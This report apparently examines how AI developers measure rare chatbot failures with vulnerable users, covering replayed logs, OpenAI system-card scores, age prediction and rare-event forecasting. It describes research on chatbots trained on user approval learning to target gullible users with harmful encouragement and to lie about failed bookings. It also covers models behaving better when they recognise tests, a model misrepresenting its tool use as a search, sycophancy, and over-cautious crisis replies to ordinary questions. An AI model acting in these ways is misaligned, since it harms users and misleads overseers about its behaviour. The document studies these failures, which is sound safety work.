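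Simulations also cannot show how common a failure is among the public, because researchers choose how many of the simulated users are psychotic. Language models often play both the patient and the judge, which the SIM-VAIL team acknowledges is a weakness. If models tend to overlook a subtle kind of harm, the simulated patient is unlikely to elicit it and the judge is unlikely to flag it.

Replaying real logs avoids the need to invent a user, but it has other problems. When Moore and colleagues replayed the conversation histories to GPT-4o, it produced delusional replies 50% of the time, compared with 86% in the original conversations, most of which had also involved GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen these stretches because they contained bad replies, so some improvement on a second try was likely by chance alone. The replay also lacked ChatGPT's memory and system prompts, so it may understate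 the risk in the real product.

The users' messages were fixed too, so if a new model challenged a delusion, the next user message in the log was still a reply to the old model's agreement. The test can show how a model behaves when it enters a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not whether the conversation would have gone wrong with that model.

### Training on the approval of a susceptible few

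The experiments so far tested finished chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models themselves, to see what happens when a developer rewards user approval and a few users approve of harmful replies. Their main example was a chatbot that people consulted about personal problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Training worked as follows:

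1. A language model wrote thousands of opening situations. Some descriptions implied that the user was gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot, others that the user was independent.
2. The chatbot, a small safety-trained model called Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replied.
3. A second copy of Llama played the user and rated the reply. The researchers call a user "gameable" if harmful behaviour can win that user's approval. Here, gameable users liked encouragement to give in to the temptation, and the others preferred sound advice.
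4. The training software made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The updated chatbot then went through the process again.

The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds when every user was gameable. When only 2% were, it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The exact cues made little difference, and the chatbot did not need to be told that these users were gullible.

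A hypothetical example shows why training leads to this behavior. Suppose the 2% of users who are gameable rate encouragement at 0.9 and sound advice at 0.3, while the other 98% rate encouragement at 0.1 and sound advice at 0.8.

| The chatbot's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116 |
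| Encouragement for gameable users only | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802 |

Targeting the users whose ratings can be gamed earns the highest rating. A chatbot can learn this strategy in training as long as something in the conversation distinguishes these users from the others. The developer would see average satisfaction rise slightly and might take this for an improvement.

An average safety score would be just as misleading. If 2% of users were gameable, and the chatbot gave harmful replies to 90% of them and to nobody else, 1.8% of all replies would be harmful. If only 0.07% of users were gameable, the figure would be 0.06%. A public benchmark might not detect the problem at all, because its prompts may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran their models through standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the model trained with 2% gameable users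 scored no worse than it had before training.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, in some runs up to 75% of the training data, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes had a side effect. In one scenario, where a booking tool kept failing, the chatbot had learned to tell users that their booking had gone through. When trained on the filtered data, it stopped lying but tried to talk users out of the trip.

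The study used only simulated users, whose ratings the researchers had designed to be exploitable. The personal-problem conversations were only one exchange long, and the 2% minority is nearly 30 times the share of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The team reports that the targeting showed little sign of fading at smaller shares. It also found that training on user feedback made other models harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters, about three times the size of the main one. It remains unknown how small a minority would be enough in a commercial system, where millions of ratings cover every subject.

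Later work supports parts of the result. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) adapts three of the original scenarios and includes both gameable and other users in two of them. The researchers found that safety training could increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on how they designed the scenario. Developers therefore cannot assume that more safety training will make a model harder to corrupt.

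*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the training of chatbots already in public use. The developers built models to predict when users would press thumbs-up, but concluded that these were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often pressed the button at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the predictors gave flattery higher scores. The share of positive ratings also differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could guess the rating from the activity, regardless of the reply's quality. The developers kept the predictors only as an additional score for ranking replies.

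Neither follow-up shows a released chatbot singling out vulnerable people, and the April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users of every kind. But such targeting would be harder to discover than the update's flattery was, because most users would have nothing to complain about.

### Putting the rare user in the test

Williams and colleagues could see the targeting because they could examine conversations with gameable users. In one demonstration they gave the trained chatbot two situations that differed only in the user's character, and it treated the two users differently. GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model used as a judge, recognised the harmful replies in the personal-problem conversations but was less reliable with subtler manipulation. If a chatbot fails with 90% of gameable users, conversations with two of them have a 99% chance of including at least one failure.

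A developer could run tests like these before release. The 79 psychotic prompts did not depend on ChatGPT having 800 million users, and developers could have turned the patients Østergaard imagined in 2023 into test prompts that same week. But somebody has to think of a user before an experiment can include them. Few testers would have thought of a bereaved woman who worked with language models and looked for a digital copy of her brother, and a user nobody has imagined will probably first appear in production traffic.

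## What changed after companies made repairs

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to users with signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or emotional reliance. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's replies. OpenAI has since tested each new model for the same problems, so the results show whether the repair worked and lasted.

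### The October 2025 update

OpenAI measured the effect of its repairs in ordinary traffic, in offline evaluations of more than 1,000 difficult conversations per subject, and in clinicians' ratings of about 1,800 replies.

| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in traffic | Score on difficult conversations | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
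| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The traffic figures and the scores both compare the update with the 15 August version of GPT-5. A reply is undesired if it does not fully follow OpenAI's guides, so the category could include a kind answer that left out a recommended step as well as an answer that confirmed a delusion.

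According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), staff built the mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that existing models were handling badly, so the August model's score of 27% does not mean that it failed 73% of users with delusions. Suppose a model mishandles one in 1,000 conversations about delusions. If staff collected 1,000 of those failures and tested the model on them again, it might fail most of them, even though it handles 99.9% of conversations about delusions well.

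Testing a model on its past failures can also make a repair look better than it is, because a model that failed by bad luck will often succeed on a second try. Luck explains little of this improvement, though, because the August model still failed nearly three-quarters of the mental health conversations when OpenAI ran the new tests on it. OpenAI's use of the same guides to teach and score the model is a bigger reason for doubt, since the score partly measures how well the model learned the guides.

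The clinicians found that poor replies fell by 39%, less than the other figures imply. In August OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If the October update then removed 65% of the remainder, the total fall would be about 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35). The clinicians were judging difficult conversations, where progress may have been slower.

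The clinicians also often disagreed, with two giving the same verdict on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Such disagreement makes a real improvement look smaller. If each clinician misjudged 15% of replies at random, two would agree about 75% of the time. If the true share of bad replies then fell from 40% to 10%, the clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 22%, or about half instead of three-quarters. Their figures may therefore be compatible with OpenAI's. But they may also have objected to faults that the guides do not cover, in which case the automated scores would be too favorable.

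### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

After the update, OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard tests and published the scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Most releases had an Instant version, which answers quickly, and a Thinking version, which reasons before answering.

The first new model, GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, did worse than the October version of GPT-5 on both mental health and emotional reliance. It failed 11.7% of the difficult mental health conversations, up from 5.6%, and its failure rate on emotional reliance rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) calls these regressions slight. It also reports early A/B test results that suggested a small improvement on mental health and a possible decline on emotional reliance.

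OpenAI had little confidence in either A/B result because undesired replies were rare and the tests were fairly small. It later estimated that 0.0054% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's replies in ordinary traffic broke its mental health rules. By the sample-size formula for rare events, detecting a 20% increase in that rate would take about 8 million replies in each arm of a test.

The October repair had also missed a model that many people used. GPT-5 Thinking passed only 47% of the mental health conversations, while the updated default model passed 94%. The Thinking version's pass rate rose to 68% with GPT-5.1 and 92% with GPT-5.2.

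GPT-5.2 Instant, released in December 2025, passed 99.5% of the mental health conversations, but other problems appeared. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) discloses that the model refused fewer requests for sexualised text, so the company added safeguards outside the model. Data Phoenix's *GPT-5.3 Instant will hopefully stop telling users they are not broken* describes people who asked ordinary questions, were told to take a breath, and reportedly cancelled their subscriptions in frustration.

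A false alarm of this kind does little harm to each person but can affect many people. A chatbot that wrongly treated 1% of 900 million weekly users as if they were in crisis would annoy 9 million people.

OpenAI designed GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, to assume less about users' feelings. It scored lower than GPT-5.2 on self-harm evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) doesn't explain the decline, but a model that stops looking for distress in ordinary questions may well overlook some real distress. In trials with real users, the company saw no increase in undesired replies about self-harm.

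With that release OpenAI also introduced simulated users in place of fixed conversations. It now counted bad replies anywhere in the conversation, not only at the end. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares four Instant models on these tests and on an older set of self-harm conversations:

| Share of replies that passed | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
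| Mental health, simulated users | 81.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated users | 97.6% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| Self-harm, simulated users | 84.2% | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.3% |
| Self-harm, older set | 83.6% | 93.6% | 88.4% | 87.8% |

OpenAI had begun testing with simulated users partly because models were getting nearly perfect scores on the older tests. But GPT-5.2 Instant scored 100% on mental health in the first results OpenAI published from the new test, so the test could not show whether later models were any better.

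The self-harm results are more worrying. On the older set, failures nearly doubled, from 6.4% for GPT-5.2 to 12.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 comparable to its predecessor because it checked for a statistically significant change only from GPT-5.3, which had already done worse than GPT-5.2. If a company always compares a model only with the one before it, several small declines can add up to a large one that no single comparison detects.

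A result may also fail to reach significance only because too few conversations were tested. In the same comparison, the extremism score fell from 100% to 94.3%, but the change was not significant. Under the statistical test OpenAI used, six new failures and no improvements would have been significant, so GPT-5.5 must have failed at most five of those conversations, and the set must have contained fewer than 90. OpenAI does not give the size of the self-harm set, but reliably detecting a rise from 6.4% to 12.2% would take roughly 400 conversations per model.

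The same model can also score differently from one system card to the next. GPT-5.2 Instant passed 92.0% of the simulated self-harm test in the March card and 97.6% in the May card. The August version of GPT-5 scored 51% on emotional reliance in October 2025 and 69% in November. OpenAI warns that scores vary and that it uses the latest version of each older model. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable within one card, though differences of a few points may not be meaningful even there.

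The Thinking models did better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the full GPT-5.5 scored 95.9% on the older self-harm test, below GPT-5.4's 98.7% but close to GPT-5.2's 96.1%.

### Difficult conversations and ordinary traffic

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that 1.5% of the model's replies broke the mental health rules in tests with simulated users designed to provoke failures. OpenAI also replayed recent conversations that were broadly representative of traffic, and estimated that 0.0027% of the model's replies would break the same rules. The rate with simulated users was more than 500 times as high.

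The lower figure could hide a much higher failure rate in conversations about mental health, because almost none of the replayed conversations were about it. If all ChatGPT replies failed at the lower rate, 2.5 billion messages a day would produce 67,500 failures. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 250,000 messages a day show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If every failure were a reply to one of those messages, more than a quarter of the 250,000 would get a bad reply.

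The real share is probably lower, because the rules also cover isolated delusions, the automated grader may raise false alarms, and other safeguards stop some replies before users see them. But neither 98.5% nor 99.9973% measures how likely a psychotic user is to get a bad reply. Readers could know that only if OpenAI published the failure rate among ordinary conversations that show signs of psychosis.

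### GPT-6 and the tests for minors

When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it introduced tests focused on users under 18. The tests use difficult examples from real traffic about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI also said it runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use the models that way.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for minors, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. OpenAI had built the protections for minors into the model's training. The company also reported significant gains in conversations where no single message reveals that the user intends self-harm or violence. It tested a safeguard that carries warning signs from one conversation to the next. That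 safeguard addresses a weakness OpenAI admitted in August 2025.

The 27% figure from August 2025 and the results for GPT-6 cannot be read as a single trend, because OpenAI has changed its policies, graders and test conversations. It warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. Changing a test that models have mastered is sensible, but also running the original conversations on each new model would show whether the first repair still worked.

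### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers confirmed part of the improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies children's use of media, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, whereas GPT-4o tended to recommend a crisis line. But Nina Vasan, who directs the psychiatrists' laboratory, said GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations, and its own test of difficult long exchanges had shown over 95% reliability.

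The MIT laboratory that worked with OpenAI on the 28-day trial also found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated mental health crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

Shen and colleagues found no clear difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, but they ran their experiment before the October repair. *DelusionEval* is harder for OpenAI to dismiss because it came later and used real logs. In that test, GPT-5.4 produced more delusional replies as the conversation history grew, although OpenAI's own tests with simulated users had found few failures in the model. Companies and outsiders agree that replies to obvious crises have improved, but disagree about long conversations.

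### The users who lost GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It had tried to make the new model less sycophantic, and some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying subscribers.

In October Altman wrote that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, was more conversational and did worse on emotional reliance. Commercial pressure worked against the repair, though this sequence does not prove that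 it caused the decline.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that newer models had much of the warmth people had liked, and that it wanted to focus on the models most people used.

The 0.1% figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among the subscribers who could choose it. If the figure means 0.1% of 900 million weekly users, that is 900,000 people, or nearly 2% of about 50 million subscribers. If it means 0.1% of daily users, the number is smaller. Either way, GPT-4o's remaining users were similar in number to the users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whose safety had been a reason for the repair.

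Nobody has measured how many of these people were harmed when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. OpenAI's emotional reliance tests score what a model writes, so they cannot detect distress caused by removing it. Some users may have been better off without GPT-4o, since it had produced most of the messages in the Stanford logs of delusional conversations. Keeping it as an option was also risky, because the users who sought it out probably included many of the most attached. A developer could reduce both risks by giving long notice, moving people to another model gradually and watching for signs of crisis among the heaviest users.

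### Safeguards outside the model

OpenAI also changed its software to reroute sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which protected some people who had gone back to GPT-4o. Rerouting works only if the software detects the distress, and the conversations it misses may well be those where the danger is least obvious.

Break reminders depend on the length of a session rather than on what the user writes, so they could help people who lose sleep to a chatbot even when each reply is sensible. But the users who most need a break may be the least likely to take one, and someone in a manic episode can easily dismiss a reminder. OpenAI could measure the effect by randomly varying when the reminder appears and comparing how long people keep chatting.

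Parents can receive an alert if their child seems to be planning self-harm, but only if they have linked their ChatGPT account to the child's. This leaves out teenagers who use ChatGPT without logging in or whose parents don't know they use it.

Character.AI took the blunter approach of barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November 2025, after first limiting them to two hours a day. The ban meant the company did not have to make a character safe for a suicidal 14-year-old. But minors attached to a character lost it, as GPT-4o's users did, and those who could pass as adults kept their access.

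### Age prediction at scale

Safeguards for minors depend on knowing who is a minor. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the rollout of age prediction began on 20 January. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that the system uses when people use ChatGPT, how long they have had an account and what age they gave when signing up. If it predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT blocks content including graphic violence, sexual role-play and depictions of self-harm. An adult flagged by mistake can prove their age with a selfie. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that predictions can change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may be moved to the teen version.

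Suppose 10% of 900 million weekly users, or 90 million, are under 18. The table compares two possible settings for the system, and all its rates are assumed.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors correctly identified | 90% | 98% |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 5% | 15% |
| Minors treated as adults | 9 million | 1.8 million |
| Adults treated as minors | 40.5 million | 121.5 million |
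| Share of flagged users who are minors | 67% | 42% |

The strict setting protects 7.2 million more minors than the lenient one and inconveniences 81 million more adults. If 0.15% of minors showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the rate OpenAI estimated for its users overall, the lenient setting would treat 13,500 minors in crisis as adults each week, and the strict one 2,700.

These numbers are based on the assumption that the system makes mistakes at random. A 15-year-old who uses ChatGPT at three in the morning may look less like a typical teenager to the system, so it could miss troubled minors more often than other minors. To find out, OpenAI would have to test the system's accuracy separately on distressed users whose ages are known.

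Such errors also limit what the GPT-6 tests for minors can show. OpenAI ran them with the protections for minors switched on. A teenager the system mistakes for an adult does not get all of those protections, so the published scores do not apply to that teenager's conversations.

### Known failures and new ones

OpenAI's dedicated tests appeared well after the first signs of trouble.

| Subject | Earlier sign of trouble | Test in a system card |
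|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | Distress among Replika users, around 2020 | October 2025 |
| Delusions and mania | Emails to Altman, March 2025 | October 2025 |
| Conversations that develop with the user | Bing's long sessions, February 2023 | March 2026, with simulated users |
| Users under 18 | Lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, October 2024 | August 2026 |

The best evidence that measuring a failure helps reduce it comes from mental health. Within four months, the default model went from failing most of OpenAI's difficult conversations to failing hardly any, and outside testers also saw improvement. OpenAI was able to make this repair once it decided to look for the problem.

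OpenAI's self-harm test scores are evidence that measurement is not enough. The company had tested for self-harm longer than for delusions or emotional reliance, yet the Instant models' scores fell in 2026. OpenAI saw the decline and released the models anyway, partly because it found no increase in bad replies in trials with real users. That may have been reasonable, but such trials are worst at detecting rare failures.

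New products will also bring new kinds of conversation. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that it built to handle everything. Some people may become attached to these agents or come to believe that the agents are watching them. Tests drawn from past ChatGPT conversations don't include anyone who has lived with one.

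## Forecasting rare failures before release

A developer cannot test a new model on a billion messages, but may be able to estimate from a smaller test how often the model would fail across that many. In February 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere proposed measuring how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure, then extrapolating from the riskiest prompts. OpenAI has the unreleased model reply to messages from real past conversations and counts the bad replies.

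### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A single reply shows only whether the model failed that time. If a developer sends the same prompt 1,000 times and gets three bad replies, it can estimate that prompt's elicitation probability at 0.3%. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be among many more prompts than the developer tested. Their method has five steps:

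1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of every test prompt.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, find S, the share of prompts that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 1/100 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to those ten points. The slope, a, is negative because high scores are rare, and b is the intercept.
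5. Extend the line to n prompts. The worst of them should score about as high as the level that one prompt in n exceeds, so set S to 1/n and solve for the score.

The forecast score, Q(n), is then

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

and the forecast probability for the worst prompt is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts fails once in 1,000 replies and the tenth riskiest once in 10,000. Their scores are −1.93 and −2.22. A line through just these two points, to keep the example short, has a slope of −8.0 and an intercept of −22.4. For 100,000 prompts, ln n is 11.5, so Q is −1.36 and the riskiest prompt is forecast to fail in about 2% of replies, 20 times as often as the riskiest prompt in the test. A developer who had sampled one reply to each test prompt would almost certainly have seen no failures.

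The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs. It holds approximately for many distributions but is not guaranteed to hold for a particular model. Jones and colleagues therefore generated up to 100,000 prompts for each kind of misuse, made forecasts from a small part of them and checked the forecasts against the rest. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

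A factor of ten is a wide margin of error. If the forecast is 2%, the true rate could be 0.2% or 20%. In most of these tests, the researchers also calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer instead of sampling replies, which takes much less computation but ignores every other way of wording that answer. In a smaller experiment, they used repeated sampling. When the worst prompt went from failing less than half the time in the test to more than half the time after it, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

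"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested its forecasts only for extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold. Forecasting a day of ChatGPT traffic from 100,000 test prompts would mean extrapolating by a factor of tens of thousands.

### When the test lacks a kind of user

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Tests written by staff rarely meet this condition, and even a random sample can miss the users who matter. Only about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. The ten riskiest prompts would then all come from other users, and the line would describe how the model fails with those users.

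Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed this problem mathematically and found that missing a rare, risky kind of prompt makes the forecast too low. They also tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 others.

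Forecasts can also be too high. This happened on average with several other measures on WildChat, apparently because the scores had a ceiling that the line did not account for. Such a ceiling can arise when a classifier fails to separate the worst replies. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), an automated classifier gave nearly the same top score to very different toxic replies. A delusion classifier might likewise give its highest score both to a reply that humours an odd idea and to one that tells the user to stop taking medication. A forecast extrapolated from those scores would then depend more on the classifier's limits than on how dangerous the replies were.

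A developer could avoid the missing-user problem by making a separate forecast for users in crisis. Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania number 250,000 a day, so a test of 2,500 would require only a hundredfold extrapolation, the same as going from 900 prompts to 90,000. But Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on misuse and on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Nobody has shown that the extrapolation is accurate for replies to delusional users.

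Schwarzer and Niekum suggest instead training the model until the line predicts its worst failures accurately. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. The training needs safeguards, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so the approach remains untested on the biggest chatbots.

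### Measuring the chance of a very rare reply

Sampling a prompt thousands of times is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample replies from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration:

estimated failure rate = average of h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

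Here x is a reply, h(x) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the altered model would write it.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 replies and the altered one gives the same harmful replies once in ten. Each harmful reply from the altered model counts as one-thousandth of a failure. A sample of 500 replies from the altered model would contain about 50 harmful ones, for a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful replies.

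In tests on small open models, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It worked for sycophancy as well as for harmful requests, though the researchers tested sycophancy on only 20 leading questions. Harmless-looking changes of wording could also greatly alter the risk. Rewording one request about spreading hostility to foreigners raised a model's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. If delusional messages are as sensitive to wording, one test prompt per delusion is a poor measure of the risk to people who express the same belief differently.

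The method needs access to the model's internals, so a developer could use it on its own chatbot but an outside auditor of ChatGPT could not. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It searches in stages, keeping the prompts that produce the most extreme replies and generating similar ones. If each stage keeps the top tenth, four stages reach behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4, write extremely long answers. But a computer generates the prompts from a mathematical formula, and the researchers caution that their results are not estimates of how often real users would see the behaviour.

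*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general set of tools for finding and measuring rare outputs. According to Angell and colleagues, the paper's experiments concerned the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories. These newer methods can measure rare replies with less computation, but somebody must still supply the messages that rare users would send.

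### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI takes prompts from production traffic instead of inventing them. The researchers draw a random sample of recent user messages and cut each conversation off after the sampled message. The unreleased model writes a new reply, and another model grades it. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results.

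OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four Thinking models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

The researchers also checked whether the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall when a rate changed by at least half. It did so for 12 of 13 changes. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult conversations that earlier models handled badly, did so for seven. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on these tests, so they predicted no change. When they did predict a change, they were right seven times out of ten. None of the 13 changes involved self-harm,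 delusions or emotional reliance.

Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely recognise them as tests. When prompted by the researchers, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user.

Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also badly wrong. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but presents this as a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product, and estimate that without these differences no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since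 fixed what it suspects was the main difference.

Before seeing the results, the researchers had also predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no more accurate overall. Where rates changed by at least half, it was closer in 8 of 11 cases. That is encouraging, but a developer deciding whether to release a model does not yet know which rates will change.

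OpenAI's main measure of error treats underestimates and overestimates by the same factor equally. But an underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model to the public, while an overestimate usually delays the release. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method that lets developers penalise underestimates more heavily.

### Forecasts for self-harm, delusions and emotional reliance

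The 20 behaviours include giving unsafe help with self-harm, reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and encouraging harmful dependence on the chatbot. The table shows the number of bad replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release | GPT-5.2 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Delusions and mania | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |

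For all three, assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2 would have given a better forecast than the simulation.

Chance could explain the errors for self-harm and delusions. The forecasts came from about 200,000 replayed conversations, so a forecast of 3.1 per 100,000 is based on only about six bad replies. A count of six is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 6.5 per 100,000, which includes the 5.2 that OpenAI later measured.

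The error for emotional reliance is too large to be explained by sampling chance. About 21 bad replies in the simulation are compatible with a rate of up to about 16 per 100,000, half the rate after release. If all of ChatGPT's traffic had matched this sample, at 2.5 billion messages a day, the forecast would have missed more than 500,000 bad replies daily. One possible cause is that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after collecting the conversations for the forecast and before releasing GPT-5.4. Some of GPT-4o's most attached users may have moved to the newer model, bringing conversations of a kind that was less common in the sample.

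Sycophancy, the fault that forced OpenAI to withdraw the April 2025 update, is not among the 20 behaviours. A replay would have produced many flattering replies from that model, but a grader looking only for these 20 would not have counted them as sycophantic. The researchers therefore also run an automated search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet. They found that this search would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This is only one success, and the fault was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they claimed only that they would have found any new fault that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming the search detected every fault with at least ten examples.

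A forecast can match the later measurement even if both are wrong about the harm, because the same grader produces both numbers. If the grader misses subtle encouragement of a delusion, it will miss it both before and after release.

### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI says the simulation in its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If each user still sends as many messages as in 2025, the current volume is about 5 billion messages a day, and a failure at that limit would happen about 25,000 times a day.

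The limit is high for failures that affect only rare users. Among 200,000 random messages, only about 20 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a failure limited to replies to these messages would have to affect 1 reply in 20 to reach the limit. A model could tell 4% of these users to stop taking their medication, which would be 20,000 bad replies a day, and still be below the limit. The broad category of delusions and mania is about ten times above the limit, so OpenAI can measure it, but a rarer and more dangerous failure within it may not show up.

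OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 30 million conversations. If the failure occurred at the same rate per message, it would still happen about 500 times a day.

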